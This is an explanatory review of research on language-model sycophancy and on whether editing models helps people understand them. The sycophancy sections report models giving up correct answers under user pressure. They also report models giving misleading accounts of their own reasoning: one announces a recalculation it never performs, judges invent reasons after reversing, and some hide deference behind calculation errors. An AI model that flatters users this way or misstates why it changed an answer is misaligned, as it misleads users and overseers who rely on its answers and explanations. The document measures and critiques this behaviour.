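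Some models almost never become more accurate when told that their answer is wrong. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that a Qwen and a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of the cases where they had first been right, and to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they had first been wrong. At those rates, a challenge would improve accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about 25% of the time.

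With two labels, $r$ is always 1, because changing a wrong answer makes it right. This can make a classifier of offensive messages look better at correcting itself than it is.

### Newer models

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. They challenged every answer in two separate conversations, and counted the correct answers each time:

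| Model | At first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 correct answers when the user expressed doubt and 30 when the user said it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning nine when the user expressed doubt and 93 when told it was wrong. These results may depend heavily on the questions. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned only 20% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?", although that test had just 20 cases.

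A test that cuts replies short can also make a model look unable to correct itself. Lee limited replies to 96 tokens in one test and 1,024 in another. With the shorter limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy barely changed. With the longer limit, it corrected 43% and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points, even though it also abandoned slightly more correct answers.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, October 2026) is the broadest recent measurement. In it, 11 models judged whether the narrators of 240 short accounts had acted wrongly. GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer only twice in 24,000 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its answer either.

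Models differed in whether a stated opinion or a bare objection changed their answers more often. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict than when the user made no such remark, but only five points more often when the user just said "I don't think your answer is right". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across the models, the ranking for stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking for bare objections, so a single score for how easily a model changes its answer would be misleading.

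### Four challenges to the same answer

"Are you sure?" can prompt a model to check its work or to give in. A user can learn more by comparing several challenges. Suppose a language model has labelled the message about the drag brunch offensive:

| Challenge | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" | The effect of an objection without a reason |
| False argument | "Throwing shade means handing out sun hats, so nobody was insulted." | Whether a bad reason is enough |
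| True argument | "In drag slang, throwing shade is playful teasing, and the writer loved it." | Whether a good reason does more |
| Irrelevant remark | "I had pancakes this morning." | The effect of another message and another chance to answer |

Each challenge should start from a fresh copy of the conversation, just after the first answer, and end with the same request for a final label. The two arguments support the same label and should be about equally long, so that they differ mainly in whether they are true. If both work equally well, the quality of the argument may not affect the model's answer, or the model may lack knowledge of what the phrase means. Asking for the meaning in a separate conversation would help distinguish these cases. The user should also challenge correct labels with false arguments for the wrong label.

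No study seems to have run exactly this set, but several have tested parts of it. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) gave models that had answered correctly an argument for a wrong answer, without suggesting that a user disagreed. GPT-5.1 changed 23% of its correct answers, and a small Llama model changed 97%. GPT-5.1's figure rose to 30% when the prompt also attributed the argument to GPT-5.1 itself, in an earlier session.

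In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models true arguments in the form of a reference note with supporting evidence. On average, the note corrected 54% to 64% of each model's wrong answers. The same content corrected only 40% to 56% when the user presented it as a personal opinion. If the models were simply agreeing with the user, the second version should have corrected at least as many answers.

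A true argument may also work just because it contains the answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 81 trivia questions that it had got wrong twice. Asking again several more times fixed two of them, whereas stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. When a question has many possible answers, a fifth challenge should therefore name an answer without arguing for it. This isn't needed with two labels, because any objection already implies the other one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds this kind of challenge to an existing benchmark in which only some challenges named an answer.

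The closest equivalent to an irrelevant remark in Huang and Zhang's study is an insult, such as "You are so stupid." Insults changed answers by only about two or three points on average, but they are an imperfect control because an insult also implies that the answer was bad.

*Wavering Oracles* (2026) summarises a model's reactions as the share of wrong answers it fixes after a correct suggestion, minus the share of correct answers it abandons after a wrong one. Both rates are worth reporting, because a model with rates of 90% and 80% gets the same score as one with 20% and 10%, even though the first accepts most suggestions and the second rejects most.

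### Separating the objection from chance

An answer can also change by chance, even when no one objects to it. Suppose a model labels the brunch message offensive in 80% of fresh conversations. After it gives that label, an independent second answer would differ 20% of the time.

In a continuing conversation, the model also sees its first answer, which usually makes a change less likely. Huang and Zhang therefore replay the same conversation with only the objection deleted, and subtract:

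$$\Delta = P(\text{change} \mid \text{objection}) - P(\text{change} \mid \text{no objection})$$

If the label changes in nine of 20 replays with the objection and two of 20 without it, the estimated effect is 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 25 points either way. With 100 replays of each kind and the same rates, the margin would be about 11 points.

Measuring how often a model changes its answer when nobody objects can be an important control. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection, and counting all changed answers would have wrongly attributed these changes to the user's objections. Laban and colleagues avoided most randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word. But that method can't distinguish an answer with a probability of 51% from one with a probability of 99%, and the first is much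 easier to overturn.

Sampling a model's answers before challenging it helps distinguish deference from uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times, then suggested a wrong answer. On economics questions, it switched 5.5% of the time when all 50 answers had agreed and 21.9% of the time when they had varied. Guo and colleagues count only switches from unanimous answers as pure sycophancy, meaning deference that uncertainty can't explain.

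Repeated sampling can establish that the objection changed the answer, but not whether the model reassessed the question or just went along with the user.

### Changing the answer but not the estimate

To separate the effect of a user's disagreement from its content, *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) shows a model two competing answers, either as its own answer and a user's rebuttal or side by side for it to judge. Models often accepted a wrong rebuttal even when they could pick the right answer in the side-by-side comparison.

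Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged reasoning models up to eight times per question. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when Qwen3-32B first switched to a wrong answer, its written reasoning still reached the right one in about half of cases. In one example, after a user asked "Are you sure?" about the location of tonsil tissue, the model's reasoning again reached the correct option, C, but the model answered D.

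Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the reasoning. In 84% of these mismatched cases, the correct letter was still the most probable. This is good evidence that the model's estimate had survived the challenge, at least up to that point.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), however, found that in models that process images as well as text, the reasoning and the answer usually changed together. The average gap between them was 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 after several. This gap isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' figure, because it covers all the answers and theirs covers only those that had just changed.

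A model that defers to a user is also not necessarily trying to please them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four current models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This suggests that the models treated the claim as evidence and gave it too much weight, though a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

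A model's refusal to change its answer is also ambiguous. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 sometimes failed to learn from a correct one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) similarly found that models tend to stick to their first choice even when the evidence is against it.

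Training a model not to defer can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained a Llama model to keep its correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence fell by 54 points.

### Reasons given for a changed answer

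When a model changes its answer, it usually gives a reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with the change. In an example from Huang and Zhang, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether a number would be above or below 93.5 after 54 rounds of arithmetic. It correctly answered "smaller" (the true value was 87). When the user favoured "larger", the model said it would recalculate more carefully, but it showed no new calculation, reported a value of 94 and switched to "larger".

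Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently on the same kind of problem. Without an objection, 15% of its replies contained visible calculations. Under most of the challenges, at least 70% did, and the large majority of those replies ended with the correct answer. Whether the announcement "let me recalculate" is accurate can therefore depend on the model.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) examined language models that judge other models' work. When these judges reversed a decision under pressure, their new explanations overlapped with the old ones by only 0.23 on average. The paper treats this as a sign that the judges invented reasons after the fact. This is weak evidence, since a judge that had actually found a mistake would also need a new explanation.

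Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that step-by-step reasoning generally made models defer less, but sometimes hid the deference behind calculation errors or one-sided arguments. A reader who saw only the finished argument could mistake it for the reason for the model's answer.

*Epistemic Regret Minimization* provides more direct evidence by varying the feedback itself. It gave GPT-5.2 and an older GPT-4 model critiques of correct answers. Some answers changed when the feedback included a statement that the model had previously made an error, but none changed when the same kind of critique came without that statement. A model that attributed its change of answer to the critique's content would have been wrong about the cause, though this test was also small.

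A user can run a similar check on the brunch message. Suppose the model replies, "You're right, throwing shade is affectionate here," and changes its label. The user can start a new conversation and put that sentence before the message, without objecting to anything. If the model still labels the message "offensive", the stated reason wasn't enough to produce the change. If it answers "not offensive", either the reason or the objection could have caused the original change. The user can then object to the label on a plainly abusive message. If the model gives a new reason and switches that label too, the objection is the likelier cause of both changes.

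## Whether people understand a model better when they can change it

Someone could run all of these tests on the brunch message without getting better at predicting how the classifier will treat the next message. Two controlled studies from 2026 compared people who could change a model, or its internal states, with people who used another kind of explanation. One found large gains, and the other was inconclusive.

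### Reading and writing a model's rules

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExplain, a tool that displays a small neural network's behaviour as a decision tree. Each tree is a flowchart of yes/no tests, such as whether a house is larger than a certain size, and each path through it ends in a prediction of "high" or "low". The networks predicted income, house prices or heart disease risk, each from four or five features.

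CoExplain can convert in both directions. To explain a network, it trains a tree to imitate the network's predictions. To apply a tree that a user has written, it builds a network that follows the same rules. Each test becomes a pair of units, one for "yes" and one for "no", with values between 0 and 1. If $p$ and $q$ are the values for two conditions, the network combines them like this:

$$p \text{ and } q = \max(0,\; p+q-1), \qquad p \text{ or } q = \min(1,\; p+q)$$

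If $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, "and" gives 0 and "or" gives 1, as they should. Because the result is an ordinary network, the software can train it further on data and then turn it back into a tree.

The study had 43 participants from a university, in three groups:

- *Read-only (15 people).* They saw the tree for a network trained on data and couldn't change it.
- *Editing (14 people).* They wrote their own tree, and the network followed it. The software showed them how accurate their tree was.
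- *Co-editing (14 people).* They also wrote a tree, but they could ask the software to suggest better thresholds or a different arrangement of the tests.

Everyone then did forward simulation on 20 cases for each of the three tasks. They predicted the network's output without seeing the tree, predicted it again with the tree in view, and then saw the network's output and the true answer. The two groups that wrote rules could revise them as they went along. These are the shares of correct predictions:

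| Task | Tree | Read-only | Editing | Co-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Hidden | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Income | In view | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House prices | Hidden | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| House prices | In view | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | Hidden | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Heart disease | In view | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that editing improved people's understanding of the AI.

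### Predicting one's own rules

However, the groups were predicting different models. The read-only group had to predict a network that had learned from data, while the editing group had to predict one that followed rules they had written themselves, and the instructions told them so. The editing group could score well by remembering and applying their own rules, and one of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

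Suppose a user replaces the tweet classifier with a rule that lets through every message containing "loved". The user can predict the new classifier's decisions almost perfectly, but knows no more than before about why the old one flagged the brunch message.

The rewritten models also behaved quite differently from the original. On data like that used to train the original networks, those networks were right 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for the co-edited models and 59.8% for the edited ones. When there are only two possible answers, two models whose accuracies differ by 19.1 points must disagree on at least 19.1% of cases. If the original and edited models made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only

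$$0.789 \times 0.598 + 0.211 \times 0.402 \approx 0.56$$

of cases. An editor who knew the edited model perfectly, and assumed that the original behaved the same way, would therefore predict the original correctly at most 81% of the time, and perhaps only 56%. The read-only group averaged 63% with the tree hidden, though possibly on a different mix of cases. Nobody asked the editors to predict the original network, so we don't know whether they would have done better than that.

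The read-only group also had a deliberately difficult task. Chen and colleagues split each dataset in two, for example by the age of the house. Everyone first studied a guideline rule based on one part of the data, but the read-only group's network had learned from the other part. This network was right only 49.5% of the time on data like the part used for the rule, so the rule would often have led the group to the wrong prediction.

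The other two groups could build the guideline rule into their models. Turning an edited tree into the guideline rule took an average of 3.1 changes, compared with 13.7 for the read-only tree. Some of the difference in scores must therefore come from how well each model matched what people already knew. A fairer comparison group would have read the tree of a model that agreed with the guideline rule.

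Seeing the tree barely raised the read-only group's score for house prices. The trees in this study matched their networks' predictions about 97% of the time, so people could have scored far higher by following the branches. Some may have misread the tree, while others may have trusted their own judgement, since the instructions warned that the AI could be wrong. One participant objected that the tree gave a house a low price for having *more* bedrooms. People evidently struggle to use an explanation that conflicts with their expectations. Rewriting the model removes this conflict but doesn't help them understand the original model.

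Participants also may not have been assigned to their groups at random. Chen and colleagues report that they were, but also report including predictions from 14 people in an earlier design study, and these 14 appear to be the entire editing group.

### The case for writing rules

Chen and colleagues attribute their results to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. On this view, someone who writes a rule has to think through every branch, and so learns the model's logic. Consistent with this, the editing group rated their understanding of the AI's decisions at 1.69 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.31 for the read-only group.

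The co-editing group provides better evidence because its members hadn't written all of their model's rules. They accepted about 90% of the software's suggested changes, yet they predicted the resulting models about as well as the editing group predicted theirs. They also spent less time editing, 3.4 minutes compared with 7.2. Some learned from the suggestions. One participant didn't understand at first why the suggested rules gave so little weight to age, but came to accept that age wasn't a strong factor. That participant learned something about the data, and possibly about any model that learns from it.

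To isolate the effect of writing the rules, a study would need people to predict the same model. Each editor could have a partner who studies the editor's finished rules for the same length of time, and then both would predict the edited model. If the editor did better, writing the rules might have helped, or the rules might have suited the editor's existing beliefs. A third person who builds the same tree from step-by-step instructions would help separate these explanations.

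If a hospital adopts an edited model, its staff need to understand that model, so these results are encouraging apart from the loss of accuracy. But they provide little evidence that editing helps people understand an existing model. Kulesza and colleagues' study of an email classifier avoided this problem, because it tested people on new topics with a classifier they hadn't corrected.

### Moving internal states between prompts

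PatchLens, the browser tool for copying activations between prompts, leaves the model unchanged. For each prompt, it shows a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell lists the top words at that point, much as in LM-Debugger.

A user can drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. For example, Llama 3.1 70B completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user drags the layer 20 state from the end of "Eiffel Tower" in a matching prompt to the end of "Colosseum", the model answers "Paris" instead.

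Lincroft and colleagues recruited 61 people with no formal background in AI and assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a tool that shows how the parts of GPT-2 turn a prompt into a prediction. Users of Transformer Explainer can enter their own text and adjust how randomly the model picks its next word, but they can't alter its internal states. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) describes an evaluation in which 90 non-experts used the tool, read a blog post or watched a video. The tool's users answered more questions correctly than the others, according to Lincroft and colleagues, so it was a demanding comparison for PatchLens.

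After using PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the result doesn't establish which tool taught more.

The study was too small to detect a modest difference reliably. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.78 questions. The smallest difference that a study can detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

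$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.78 \approx 2.2 \text{ questions}$$

which matches the figure that Lincroft and colleagues report. To detect a difference of 1.22 questions equally reliably, they would have needed about 200 participants.

Their other analyses all favoured Transformer Explainer too, but some by less. The difference was 0.91 when they left out a question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens activities never introduced. It was 0.54 when they put back six people they had excluded. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start.

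### Asking one's own questions

In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. The design of the tools explains part of this difference. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its activities suggest that users try their own, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already on the screen.

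PatchLens users often based their own questions on the activities. In one activity, the prompt includes a claim that the user has already told the model their favourite colour, and the model has to complete "My favorite color is". This shows that the model has only the text in its prompt. One participant tried the same thing with a favourite kind of pet. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that whether people explore depends more on whether a tool has shown them what to ask than on whether it allows exploration. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the tools differed in many ways and that the study didn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

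They also suggest that the test's wording may explain the inconclusive result, since a question that uses terms only one tool teaches can miss what users of the other have learned. A bigger limitation is that the questions were about language models in general, such as whether a chatbot produces its reply one token at a time. None asked participants to predict what Llama would do, so even a clear result would not have shown whether moving internal states helps people predict a particular model. A better test would show people two new prompts, mark the cell to copy, and ask them what the model will answer.

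PatchLens users may have been somewhat overconfident. They rated their understanding higher than the other group did (3.45 versus 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%), though neither difference is statistically clear. An earlier workshop on reading a model's internal states, with 13 philosophy students, made some participants less confident. One of them, who had a background in computer science, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues see this as a healthy correction, because these students were making competent observations at the time.

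Changes that don't affect the answer are a particular problem for beginners. When copying a state leaves the answer the same, a researcher learns that this state alone wasn't enough to change it, but a beginner may think the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and didn't think it had ever worked.

### Interactive articles about language models

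Lincroft and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that interactivity alone may not be enough to teach people about language models. Its 605 participants got an interactive article, a PDF with the same content, or no tutorial. Each person had one of four topics. The interactive article on language models lets readers change the words in a sentence and see how a model would fill in a blank. Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about what could go wrong with an AI system and how to fix it.

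Scores on the other three topics were higher after the interactive articles. On language models, all three groups' scores declined somewhat. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because they are probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how the article presented the model. Neither explanation accounts for the decline among people who had no tutorial. The later questions may have been harder.

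The same doubt applies to the gains on other topics. On how datasets reflect the views of the people who make them, correct answers rose from 53% to 67% with the interactive article, but also from 46% to 58% with no tutorial. Across all topics, the three groups did not differ reliably once Zhao and colleagues accounted for people's earlier scores. The interactive article on language models did make people more confident in their own AI literacy, which they rated 3.56 out of 5 before and 3.77 after.

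### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can read the result of a change correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature, such as the number of loans, changed while the others stayed the same. The curves therefore recorded the results of many small changes to the input.

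All nine participants correctly read from the curves whether raising a feature would raise the score. But all nine also took a curve's steepness or shape as a sign of how much the feature had contributed to the applicant's *current* score, which the curves don't show. Suppose the score is $3a + b$. The average applicant has $a = 5$ and $b = 10$, and this applicant has $a = 5$ and $b = 30$. Compared with the average applicant, the two features contribute

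$$3 \times (5 - 5) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times (30 - 10) = 20$$

The curve for $a$ is three times as steep, but $a$ contributes nothing to the difference between this applicant and the average one.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". The explanation leaves out details of how it works, and people fill the gap with their own assumptions when they want to know something it doesn't cover. Adding other explanations that contained the answer often failed to help. Some participants thought a second explanation confirmed their misreading of the first. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably correct these mistakes either.

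The researchers therefore built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why not and then provides one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who afterwards answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those six that people got right:

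| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot explains the limits only | Explanation Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature's contribution to the score | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the other four questions also rose, so participants hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. For the feature contributions, it went from 67.6% with no chatbot to 80.4% with Explanation Navigator. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may explain some of their advantage over the group with no chatbot. But participants who used Explanation Navigator also did better than those whose chatbot only explained the limits, even though the two groups took about the same time.

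No one in this study changed a model, but people who do could easily make similar mistakes. All nine interviewees assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants, much as a user might generalise from the brunch message to all slang. An editing tool could warn users against generalising this way, and against dismissing the definition of "throwing shade" just because editing it didn't change the label. No one has tested whether such warnings would work for edits.

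### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have let people edit a language model's labels or facts and then tested how well they could predict the unedited model. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people customised a chatbot for emotional support and rated how well they could predict its unintended behaviour. They changed the chatbot's instructions rather than a label or a fact. Such self-ratings also measure confidence more than understanding. In InterroLang's forward-simulation study, people predicted a model's output but didn't edit the model.

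An experiment with the tweet classifier could have three groups:

- The first group chooses facts or labels to edit and sees how the model's answers change.
- The second group watches recordings of the first group's sessions.
- The third group sees an equal number of the unedited model's answers to ordinary messages.

Everyone would then predict how the *unedited* classifier labels new messages, half of which it gets wrong. If the second group did better than the third, the results of edits would be more informative than ordinary answers. If the first group did better than the second, choosing the edits would itself help.

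Such a study would need to be fairly large. In the PatchLens study, the standard deviation of the scores was about 23 percentage points. If scores varied as much here, detecting a difference of 10 points between two groups 80% of the time would take about

$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.8 \times 23.4}{10}\right)^2 \approx 86$$

people in each group. That is more than the total number of participants in either the CoExplain or the PatchLens study.
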